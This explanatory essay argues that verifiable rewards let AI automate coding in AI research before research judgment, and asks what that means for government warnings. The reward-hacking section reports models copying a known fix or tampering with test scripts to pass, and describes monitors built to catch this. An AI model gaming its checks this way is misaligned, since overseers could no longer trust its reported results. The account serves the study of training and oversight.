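# Verifiable rewards and why AI coding skill may outpace research judgment

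## The argument and the terms it uses

Automation of AI research means using AI systems to do the work of building better ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to everything from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that carry out whole projects. The leading companies pursue it openly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

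Many people expect AI to take over the coding in AI research before it can choose and design experiments well, because of how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so every attempt needs a score. For code, a program can compute that score by running tests. Such a score is called a verifiable reward, and the program that computes it (a test suite, a proof checker, a benchmark script) is a verifier. It is much harder to see how a program could score the decision to spend a month on one research question rather than another. If they are right about the order, a government could get timely warning by tracking AI's coding skill.

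### A week of AI research

Whether that inference holds depends a good deal on what tasks AI researchers do. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published a list of over sixty of these tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. The list is modeled on O\*NET, the database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET's entry for computer scientists is too coarse to use here. Its first task, to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's list sorts the work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

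Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that a language model would make fewer mistakes in long calculations if its training data included examples of someone catching and fixing an error. On Monday her team has a dozen ideas and enough computing power to try three. The team picks hers and drops another that has made no progress for weeks. She then decides how many of the new examples to include and how small a model she can use before the results stop carrying over to large ones. She also plans a control run, because any extra data might have helped. On Tuesday and Wednesday she writes a script to generate the examples, changes the training program, and spends an afternoon fixing a bug. The runs start on Wednesday night, and one fails at three in the morning and needs a restart. On Thursday she finds that errors fell by a fifth, but mostly on problems that look like the new examples,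 so she has to decide whether the model learned to check its work or only learned a format. On Friday she writes up the results, and her team argues about what to do the following week.

The table shows that week alongside the six phases, with OpenAI's short descriptions of the phases from when it used Epoch AI's scheme to classify its own agents' work.

| Phase | What it covers | In the example week | Kind of work |
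|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Picking three ideas out of twelve | Research judgment |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning the comparison and the control run | Research judgment |
| Build | Code and datasets | The script, the changes to the training program, the bug | Coding |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | The night run and its restart | Mostly coding and operations |
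| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Working out what the drop in errors means | Research judgment, with some coding |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The write-up and the argument | Mostly neither |

Research judgment here means the skill of choosing questions, designing experiments, reading results and deciding what to drop. It overlaps with coding in places. Epoch AI's "run" category covers monitoring runs in progress, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping deployed models available. Most of this is engineering, but Chan and colleagues point out that monitoring a large training run takes rules of thumb and improvised interventions, which looks more like judgment.

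Other writers divide the work differently, which can mislead readers. Chan and colleagues count writing and debugging code as part of "designing experiments", so by their definition an AI could do much of the designing without ever thinking of an experiment. Epoch AI separates design from build, and it deliberately split up tasks whose parts AI might plausibly take over at very different times. It also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 2, a person still directs the work and reviews everything, while at 4 the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request and a person supervises.

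### Research taste, time horizon and research acceleration

Research taste is the ability to pick promising ideas, and it is one part of research judgment. In principle, one can measure it as progress per experiment. Suppose two researchers each have enough computing power for twenty experiments. One finds one change that makes training 5% cheaper, and the other finds three such changes. If luck played no part, the second researcher has three times the taste by this measure, though both may write equally good code.

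Taste matters because experiments are scarce. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes researchers as constantly limited in how many experiments they can run, since each one needs engineering work, then computing power to train a model, then more work to evaluate the result. Some staff at the big laboratories have a reputation for choosing experiments that succeed, but even their choices sometimes fail. An AI could help such a laboratory by choosing better experiments. It could also help without any taste, by coding faster and botching fewer runs, so that each experiment uses fewer resources.

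An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an independent organization that tests frontier AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays software, machine learning and security professionals to do the work and times them. It then has an AI agent attempt every task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

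The two hours refer to how long the tasks take a human, not how long GPT-5 worked on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5's chance of success was about even across two-hour tasks as a whole, but it varied from task to task. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The figures are also rough. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

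The choice of tasks matters most for the argument about coding and judgment. METR's tasks are mainly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can score. They are easy to verify, meaning that anyone can check the result automatically and with little effort, both in training and while the AI works. A long time horizon on these tasks is therefore evidence of skill at coding and similar work, but not direct evidence of skill at deciding what to code.

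Research acceleration is the rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. If a company's models used to gain ten points a year on a fixed set of tests and now gain twenty, the acceleration is 2. METR (2026) estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

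A ratio of two speeds doesn't identify the cause, since more chips or more staff could raise it as well as AI could. Some forecasters want to isolate the effect of AI, so AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to a well-known 2025 scenario about automated AI research, uses a "progress multiplier", which is how much faster algorithms improve with AI's help than they would if humans worked without it. This is closer to what most people want to know, but someone has to estimate it because nobody can observe the world without the AI. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR instead asked forecasters about growth over two years in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. METR found signs that some participants still understood the question differently. A law that refers to AI research "going three times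 as fast" would need to specify which of these measures it means.

### The superhuman coder

The AI 2027 scenario also supplied the best-known description of an AI that has automated coding but not necessarily anything else. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, call it a superhuman coder and set three requirements. An AI company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must finish the coding tasks in AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must also handle coding in any of the human researchers' specialties.

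For a company with 200 research engineers, that means 6,000 agents. Each agent finishes in one working day a job that takes the company's best engineer thirty. Together, using a twentieth of the company's computing power, the agents give it the coding capacity of 180,000 copies of its best engineer, as long as it can find useful work for them.

The threshold is also much higher than passing tests, because a superhuman coder must also do coding for which nobody has supplied a verifier. Lifland and Jurkovic laid out a series of milestones toward this threshold. An AI first completes month-long projects with 80% reliability, given clear instructions and unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of the code). It then does the same in codebases of more than 500,000 lines, and after that without the tests, from a vague description of what the project should deliver. Next, it handles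 several projects that depend on one another, then the actual projects inside AI companies, and finally it meets the definition's requirements for cost and speed.

The definition leaves out ideation and prioritization, the work of having ideas and ranking them. In Epoch AI's terms, a superhuman coder must master "build" and much of "run", but may be hopeless at "decide". Lifland and Jurkovic both thought that the first superhuman coder would have at least the research taste of the median researcher at a frontier AI company, although the definition does not require it. The gap they had in mind was therefore between superhuman coding and better-than-median taste, which is much narrower than the gap between superhuman coding and no research taste at all.

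### The argument, step by step

With these terms in place, the argument fits in five lines:

1. Training improves a skill fastest when a program can check the outcome.
2. A program can check the outcome of most coding.
3. No program can check the outcome of most research judgment.
4. So AI will automate the coding in AI research before it automates research judgment.
5. So an alarm tied to coding skill will fire early, while people still choose and design the experiments.

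A coding-based warning is an alarm of this kind that fires when AI coding skill crosses a set level. A government might set the level at a time horizon of one month, or at a superhuman coder. Such a warning is attractive partly because the measurements already exist. Chan and colleagues observe that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and not the generation and ranking of research ideas, so anyone who wants to tie an alarm to a benchmark today will mostly find coding benchmarks. Epoch AI calls extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

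The conclusion that coding comes first is only about order. It would be true whether judgment followed ten weeks or ten years later. The useful quantity for a government is the lead time, the time between the warning and the event it warns of, and the five lines contain no number for it.

They also leave the event undefined. If the event is AI doing AI research without people, the lead time depends largely on how long AI's judgment lags behind its coding skill, and the dispute is over whether that lag lasts months or years. But a government may care more about a sharp acceleration in research, regardless of what AI can do by itself. Cheap and very fast coding might cause that acceleration even if people still made every important choice. In that case, AI's poor judgment would not be reassuring, and the warning could arrive at the same time as the event or after it.

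### What a government would want the warning for

*When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes some observers' fear that fully automated AI research would make capabilities rise very quickly and leave people less able to understand and control the systems. Others at the time saw AI in the laboratory as one more software tool. A warning appeals to a government that does not know which group to believe, because the government can put off expensive measures for now without giving them up.

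Chan and colleagues give several reasons why time would be valuable. Institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and faster progress would not speed up legislatures or retraining programs. Officials under pressure may adopt restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. Dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons of mass destruction, might arrive before the defenses against them. With fewer human researchers, the companies would have fewer people in a position to notice errors, and a handful of executives could end up making the decisions about very powerful systems.

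Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. They also want governments to develop systems for companies to report confidentially, for example on how much they let AI make high-stakes decisions. How much warning governments need depends on what they have prepared. A government that starts drafting its law when the alarm goes off needs at least enough time to draft it, pass it and hire inspectors. If the law is already in place and the alarm triggers it, a few months might be enough.

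## How passing tests trains a coding model

For code, training on verifiable rewards is simple enough to work through by hand. Tests also help after training, because an AI can run them while it works and fix any code that fails.

### One training step

Suppose a calendar library returns March 3 when a user adds one month to January 31. Someone reports the bug on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. A contributor then submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging. The pull request contains a fix and a new test that passes only if the result is the last day of February.

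*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team turns pull requests like this into training tasks for Alibaba's Qwen models. Its software separates the correction from the tests and restores the code to its state before the correction. The model gets the old code and the bug report, and a script runs the tests when the model finishes. Before using a task, the team confirms that the script fails on the buggy code and passes on the corrected code.

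The model works on the bug as an agent, opening files, running commands and editing the code. When it stops, the script runs the hidden tests and computes a score. *VerlTool* (2025), which presents a software framework for this kind of training, uses a typical rule. An attempt scores 1 if it ends normally and every test passes, and 0 otherwise, even if it passes nine tests out of ten.

The model makes several attempts at the same task. The attempts differ because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. If two out of eight attempts pass, the company has two scores of 1 and six of 0, and needs a way to use these scores to change the model.

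A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task and gives it a number called an advantage:

advantage = (score of the attempt − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how much the scores vary. In the example, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

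The update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the two passing attempts slightly more likely and the tokens in the six failures slightly less likely, in proportion to the advantages. GRPO also limits how far the model can move from where it started. An older method used an additional model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so training needs considerably fewer computing resources.

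Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a passing attempt spent half its time in the wrong file, the update also makes that detour more likely. Much of this effect should cancel out over thousands of attempts, since pointless detours also appear in failed attempts. But as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, a single pass or fail provides very little information from a long attempt, and attempts by software agents are expensive to run.

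### What the tasks have to be like

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the more general result that when scores are 0 or 1, the strength of a GRPO update is exactly the standard deviation of the group's scores. The strength is 0.5 when half the attempts pass, 0.43 when two out of eight pass, 0.33 when only one does, and zero when all pass or all fail.

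Task difficulty therefore matters a great deal. If a model has a 50% chance of passing, eight attempts will all pass or all fail less than 1% of the time. If it has a 5% chance, all eight will fail about 66% of the time, and the company will have paid for eight attempts from which the model learned nothing. Bay and Yearick applied this reasoning to 215,608 math problems, using a small Llama model's record of 64 attempts at each. With groups of eight, the model would have learned nothing from 44% of the problems. Larger groups help only up to a point, because 11% of the problems had the same result on all 64 attempts.

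Some models are too weak for the tasks. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) tried to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in full code repositories. Training collapsed several times before it ran stably. Even then the model didn't learn, and Verma switched to having it learn from a stronger model.

A company therefore needs a large supply of tasks that its current model solves some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves. Software is an unusually good source of such tasks because programmers have spent years publishing bug reports, corrections and tests for their own purposes, covering changes of every size from a one-line fix to a redesign.

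Attempts and checks also have to be fast, because training requires so many of them. *VerlTool* allows 90 seconds for each command, five minutes for scoring and 20 minutes for a whole attempt, and it excludes attempts that run out of time from the update. Under the 20-minute limit, eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would take at most about 2,700 hours, which 300 machines could finish in nine hours.

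### Faulty tests and reward hacking

A test suite only approximates what the person who asked for the work wanted, so training can reinforce a wrong solution that passes the tests or discourage a right one that fails them. The Qwen Team found many tasks with such faults among those it had made from real pull requests. Some bug reports were only a few words long, or referred to a private Slack discussion that the model couldn't read. Some tests checked something unrelated to the report, and others required output that reproduced a typo.

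The team built an AI judge to filter these out. It explores each task's code and tests, looking for unclear instructions and tests that don't match them. A Qwen model trained on the filtered tasks did better on two benchmarks and about the same on a third. The team also found that bad tasks were much more common among those a Qwen model had never solved. This is a concern for measuring AI progress, because a task that no model can solve may be broken rather than especially hard.

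A more serious problem is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the check without doing what the check was meant to measure. In the calendar example, the model could find the contributor's pull request online and copy the correction, or edit the test script so that it always reports success. Either way the attempt scores 1, and the update makes the model more likely to repeat the trick.

As a precaution, the Qwen Team had already removed later changes from each project's history, where the model might find the answer, and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. It then reviewed a Qwen model's training attempts, about 60% of which passed. Attempts that tampered with the test script passed only 41% of the time, so tampering didn't seem to help. But the model retrieved a copy of the solution in about 4% of attempts, and 72% of those passed.

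So the team added a monitor to the training that checks the log of each attempt for signs of a shortcut, such as opening the original pull request, and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table compares Qwen models with and without the monitor, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. The first row is the sum of the other two.

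| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed, with a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, with no shortcut found | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The model without the monitor scored nearly eight points higher on the tests, but about two fifths of its passes involved shortcuts. Late in its training, the share of attempts that passed without a shortcut dropped sharply. A company that tracked only the overall pass rate would have missed the drop, because that rate could stay high.

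The 60.5% may be too high. The same monitor that shaped the training also decided which passes counted as clean, so the bottom row includes any shortcuts it missed. The Qwen Team doesn't think a fixed check can last, because a stronger model finds new ways around it, and argues that companies will have to keep improving their verifiers as their models improve.

### Code that passes but that nobody would merge

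Even without cheating, code that passes its tests may be bad. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

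Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests didn't catch it. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Training on a pass-or-fail score doesn't discourage either fault.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise after review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The study didn't look at how the models were trained, so it can't show that training on tests caused the bad style.

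A program can usually check whether code does what its tests require, but it is much worse at checking whether other people will be able to understand and extend that code later. This qualifies the claim that a program can check the outcome of most coding, and it matters for a company whose researchers keep building on the same codebase.

### Tests while the AI works

A trained model can also use tests while doing real work. An agent that has just written a function can run the tests, read the error message, correct the function and run the tests again. Long projects depend on this because small mistakes add up.

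Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps, and any mistake left in place ruins the project. The chance of getting through 500 steps without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. Now suppose tests catch 99% of the mistakes and the agent fixes every one they catch. The agent still makes mistakes in 1% of its steps, but only one step in 10,000 leaves a mistake in place, so the chance of finishing with none is 0.9999 to the power of 500, or about 95%. If the tests caught only 90% of mistakes, the chance would be about 61%.

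By the same arithmetic, the agent has an even chance of succeeding at a project of about 69 steps if it has no tests, about 1,400 steps if tests catch 95% of its mistakes, and about 6,900 if they catch 99%. This length grows without limit as the share of mistakes caught approaches 100%.

Real projects are more complicated than the calculation assumes. If an agent misunderstands what the user wants and also writes the tests, the tests will share the misunderstanding and won't catch it. Some mistakes, such as a poor overall structure, do no visible harm until hundreds of steps later, when they are hard to fix. The calculation also treats all projects of the same length as equally hard, which they aren't.

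Still, experiments do find that agents gain from feedback as they work. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) tested agents on 134 tasks, with at least twelve hours for each. The agents could run their own checks at any time and submit their work to a separate judge that scored it on hidden cases. On 17 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points out of 100 when it worked for twelve hours continuously. It averaged 36.1 when the time was split into six two-hour runs, each starting from scratch, and only the best result was kept. Both methods had the same total time, so extra chances to get lucky can't explain the difference. The continuous run did better because the agent could build on its earlier work and the feedback it had received.

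Most of an agent's attempts can fail without doing much harm. In one *EdgeBench* task, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions, and only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Yet its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over twelve hours, because it could keep the few changes that helped and drop the rest. Without a reliable score, it would have had to guess which changes helped.

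### Greenblatt's trials with very large projects

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to find out how far this can go. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), he divides tasks into three levels by how easily someone can check the results.

The top group contains tasks that are easy to verify, both for the company during training and for the AI as it works. For example, an AI rewriting an existing program can compare the new program's output with the old one's. The next group contains tasks that the company can readily check but the AI can't. A math problem might belong here if the company has the answer on file and the AI has no way to confirm its own. The bottom group contains tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

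Greenblatt thinks the gap between the top and middle levels is much larger than the gap between the middle and bottom ones. If he is right, much of AI's lead in coding comes from the tests an agent can run while it works, and less comes from the tests in training than the usual argument suggests. In that case, a company that found a good way to score research decisions in training would still not match its results in software unless its AI could also check those decisions quickly while working.

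He also separates tasks by how much they depend on ideas that aren't already on the internet. An agent can build many programs one piece at a time and fix each piece when it fails a test. That works less well for software that runs across many machines or depends on clever algorithms, because someone has to think through the whole design.

For his trials, Greenblatt wrote a program to coordinate AI agents and gave it two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. The method relies on the AI writing many tests and benchmarks, then repeatedly improving its program against them. He judged that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on each project. In one, they matched or came close to a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, the result looked likely to be impressive but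 mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind.

Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance for the agents on what to pursue and which metrics to use, though he could reuse much of it for other projects. The agents often worked on the wrong things, stopped before trying the more difficult improvements, and had to be reminded to clean up their code. He thinks 15 minutes of human advice a day would have helped a lot, because many of the mistakes were obvious even to someone who had barely followed the project. The code was low quality, but he later found methods that he believes would have made most of it acceptable, though still not great.

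Greenblatt used these trials and other demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, to estimate what public models could do as of March 2026. On easy-to-verify software tasks that need few new ideas, he put their 50% time horizon between a month and several years, if the AI could spend about as much as a person would cost for the same work. He thinks the horizon for 90% success is much shorter.

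The 50% figure is about 20 times the models' horizon on METR's suite. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about 4, and now considers a factor well over 100 plausible. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring, but he thinks they are harder for an AI to check and improve piece by piece, and that this explains most of the gap. In the simple calculation above, tests that catch 95% of mistakes would produce a factor of 20.

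*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a commentary on METR's data, puts the doubling time in 2025 at about three and a half months. At that rate, a 20-fold increase takes about 15 months, so models would need that long to do on METR's suite what Greenblatt believes they can already do on the most favorable projects. He also expects the horizon on those projects to grow faster and faster, since an agent that can always notice and repair its mistakes could in principle keep working indefinitely.

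The factor does not carry over to ordinary work at AI companies. Greenblatt believes that the horizon on tasks picked at random from that work is a half to a third of the horizon on METR's suite. Together, his two estimates imply that the same model could have a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of software task than on another, so saying that AI can do "a month of coding" means little without a description of the tasks.

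These trials come from one researcher. Greenblatt chose the projects, hasn't disclosed what they were, and made his own estimates of how long people would have needed, so others can't repeat the work or dispute the estimates in detail.

Public evidence points the same way, however. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, an AI must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The AI can run the original program any number of times and compare the output with its own. It can also check its work against a set of visible tests, but Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that a model can't simply memorize the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would need between 2 and 17 weeks. For comparison, METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Claude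 Opus 4.5, an earlier model in the same series.

The best versions of the toolkit failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's strict rule. The models may also have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI doubts that memorization explains the results, because models also rebuilt programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild some they had memorized. Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score, 56%, when the benchmark came out, and The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that every model still failed the most complex tasks.

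Rebuilding a program is also close to the most favorable kind of coding task, since agents can consult the original to settle any question about what the new version should do. Greenblatt also tried his agents on one AI research task. Its results were just as easy to check, but the agents had to improve something that people had already optimized well. They made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and they were poor at finding good ideas, choosing which ones to investigate and deciding how much effort each deserved. Greenblatt thinks this kind of judgment is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general skills, partly because it is harder to train.

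## Why research judgment is harder to reward

To train a model on research decisions the way companies train it on code, someone would need a score for each decision. The researcher in the example week, who wanted to know whether examples of corrected errors would improve a model's calculations, had to decide which question to work on, which experiment to run, what the result meant, and when to drop a project. A program could compute some score for each of these decisions, but the obvious scores are slow, expensive or misleading.

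### What the scores would be

Her team began by choosing three of twelve ideas. The natural score for that choice is how much the three ideas improved the company's next model. The company might find this out months later, after dozens of other changes had gone into the same model, and would then have to work out how much each had contributed.

To reward the design of the experiment, a program could easily check whether errors fell. But the control run she planned doesn't reduce errors any further, and its computing power costs money. If the reward were the drop in errors per dollar, the model would learn to leave out the control. A control run prevents false conclusions, but that benefit appears only when someone later relies on the result.

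Her interpretation of the result is easier to score. If the model really learned to check its work, it should also make fewer errors on problems that look nothing like the new examples, and another experiment can test that prediction. A company could reward interpretations that lead to correct predictions, though it would have to pay for the extra experiments and discourage predictions too vague to be proved wrong.

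The decision to stop a project may be the hardest to score, because once the team drops it, nobody finds out whether two more weeks would have rescued it. To score such decisions, the company would have to continue some projects that its researchers wanted to drop.

*TastyBench*, a project on measuring research taste in language models, makes a related distinction between strategic taste, which includes choosing problems, and tactical taste, which covers designing experiments and interpreting results. Feedback on tactical decisions usually comes sooner, so tactical taste should be easier to train.

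### Slow and expensive results

When a model trains on code, its scores arrive within minutes. Training is a sequence of updates, each normally using attempts by the latest version of the model. A hundred updates take less than two days if every attempt ends in a 25-minute experiment, but 500 days if the experiment takes five days, however many experiments run side by side. A company can save time by training on attempts from older versions, but these attempts become less useful as the model changes.

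Slow experiments can also distort what the model learns. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) trained a small model on problems from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. The system ran many attempts at once and updated the model as results came in. With this setup, a one-minute solution returns ten scores in the time a ten-minute solution returns one, so it has ten times the influence on the model. On a text classification problem, the model settled on a simple statistical method that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored higher.

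Yang and colleagues corrected this by weighting each update by how long the attempt took, and the agent stopped favoring fast solutions. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) instead penalizes each action for the time it uses, at a rate that reflects how much reward the agent could otherwise have earned. This is closer to what a laboratory wants, since a good researcher also has to decide whether a slow experiment is worth the wait.

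Checking work with an experiment can cost far more than checking code with a test suite. For example, eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would require 80,000 checks. These would cost $800 if each check were a one-cent run of a test suite, but $160 million if each were a $2,000 experiment.

A $2,000 experiment is still modest, since at $2 an hour per AI chip it pays for eight chips for about five days. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build training tasks, report that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000 to create. They also cite an estimate that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing power. In the illustration, the test suites would add eight cents per task to these costs, and the experiments would add $16,000 per task.

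The largest companies could afford this. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at around $19 billion, and $160 million is less than 1% of that. But if each experiment cost $200,000, the total would be $16 billion. Cost therefore rules out training on large experiments much more clearly than on small ones. Greenblatt likewise thinks companies generally can't run reinforcement learning with the resources an AI would use in real work, but that skills learned on cheaper tasks might transfer without much difficulty.

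Companies already run many experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of which went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A company could train a model on the records of those experiments at little extra cost. But the records would usually show the outcome of only one choice per decision, whereas training on code compares eight attempts at the same problem.

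### Good results from bad decisions

When a team tests one of ten ideas, the experiment shows how that idea turned out but not how the other nine would have done. If the idea succeeds, one of the others might still have done better, and if it fails, it may still have been the best choice available.

Even a company that tests every option can end up rewarding the wrong choice. Consider two ideas that cost the same to test and would be equally valuable if they worked. Given everything anyone knows in advance, the first has a 30% chance of working and the second has a 10% chance, so choosing the second is a bad decision. If the company tests both, there are three possibilities:

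- The first works and the second fails: 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%.
- The second works and the first fails: 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%.
- Both work or both fail: 66%.

When the results differ, the bad decision gets the higher score about one time in five.

The company needs more tasks, because more attempts at the same task don't fix this. If the second idea happens to work, it works for every attempt that chose it, and training makes that choice more likely. With these odds, it would take about 30 similar pairs of ideas before the better choice's average score was two standard errors above the worse one's. If the chances were 20% and 18%, it would take about 3,000 pairs, which would cost about $12 million at $2,000 per experiment. Good taste should matter most for small differences like this, because most researchers can already spot the large ones.

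This is much less of a problem for code. A correct patch passes a good test suite nearly every time, so a single result is strong evidence of the patch's quality.

### Results that don't hold at larger scale

Researchers save money by testing ideas on small models, but some of the results don't hold for larger ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Earlier papers had reported that new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In this study, the best new optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. The ranking of two optimizers could also reverse during training.

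Many of the larger claims came from weak comparisons. Wen and colleagues found that changing a single setting in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW twice as fast on a small model. An AI rewarded for beating that recipe could therefore score well without a new idea. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) concludes that a fair comparison has to vary both model size and the amount of data per parameter, which multiplies the number of experiments needed for each score.

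Small tests can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. Epoch AI notes that much of the measured gain in training efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more as training gets larger. For some abilities, small tests provide no useful information. *Signal and Noise* (2025) cites work on benchmarks where models score no better than chance until companies train them with a lot of computing power.

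Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they argue that small experiments have been unreliable mainly because researchers didn't tune them enough. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and looked for a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and amount of training data. They found no law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size. With 64 combinations they found a rough one, and with 256 they found one that accurately predicted the results of models several times larger. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so 256 runs at that size would cost around $500 at $2 an hour.

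They used the same approach to study where to place a component called a normalization layer, a question that took the field years to settle. Their results from small models favored the arrangement that works better as models grow. This weakens the objection about scale, at least for choices about a model's design. But their largest test model had only 268 million parameters, and they expect research on training data to need different methods.

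### Experts disagree, and few examples exist

If experiments are too expensive, a company could ask experienced researchers to score the decisions. Anthropic tried to collect such judgments for TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Although it looked for pairs on which researchers agreed, it estimates that a researcher would agree with the labels only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Agreement is presumably lower on ordinary proposals.

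Experts who agree can also be wrong. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 human experts tried to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. In language processing, an AI system that was right 64.4% of the time beat them by a large margin. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out ideas written by people and by AI, and many of the AI's ideas that had looked convincing on paper did not work. A model rewarded when experts approve its proposals could learn to write convincing ones whether or not the ideas work.

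Examples to learn from are also scarce. The prediction study gathered 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers for training, while Bay and Yearick's analysis of math training covered more than 200,000 problems, each with an answer a program could check. Papers mostly describe work that succeeded, and they rarely mention the projects a team rejected or why it abandoned others. AI companies have better records of their own research, but those records cover only what their staff chose to do and write down.

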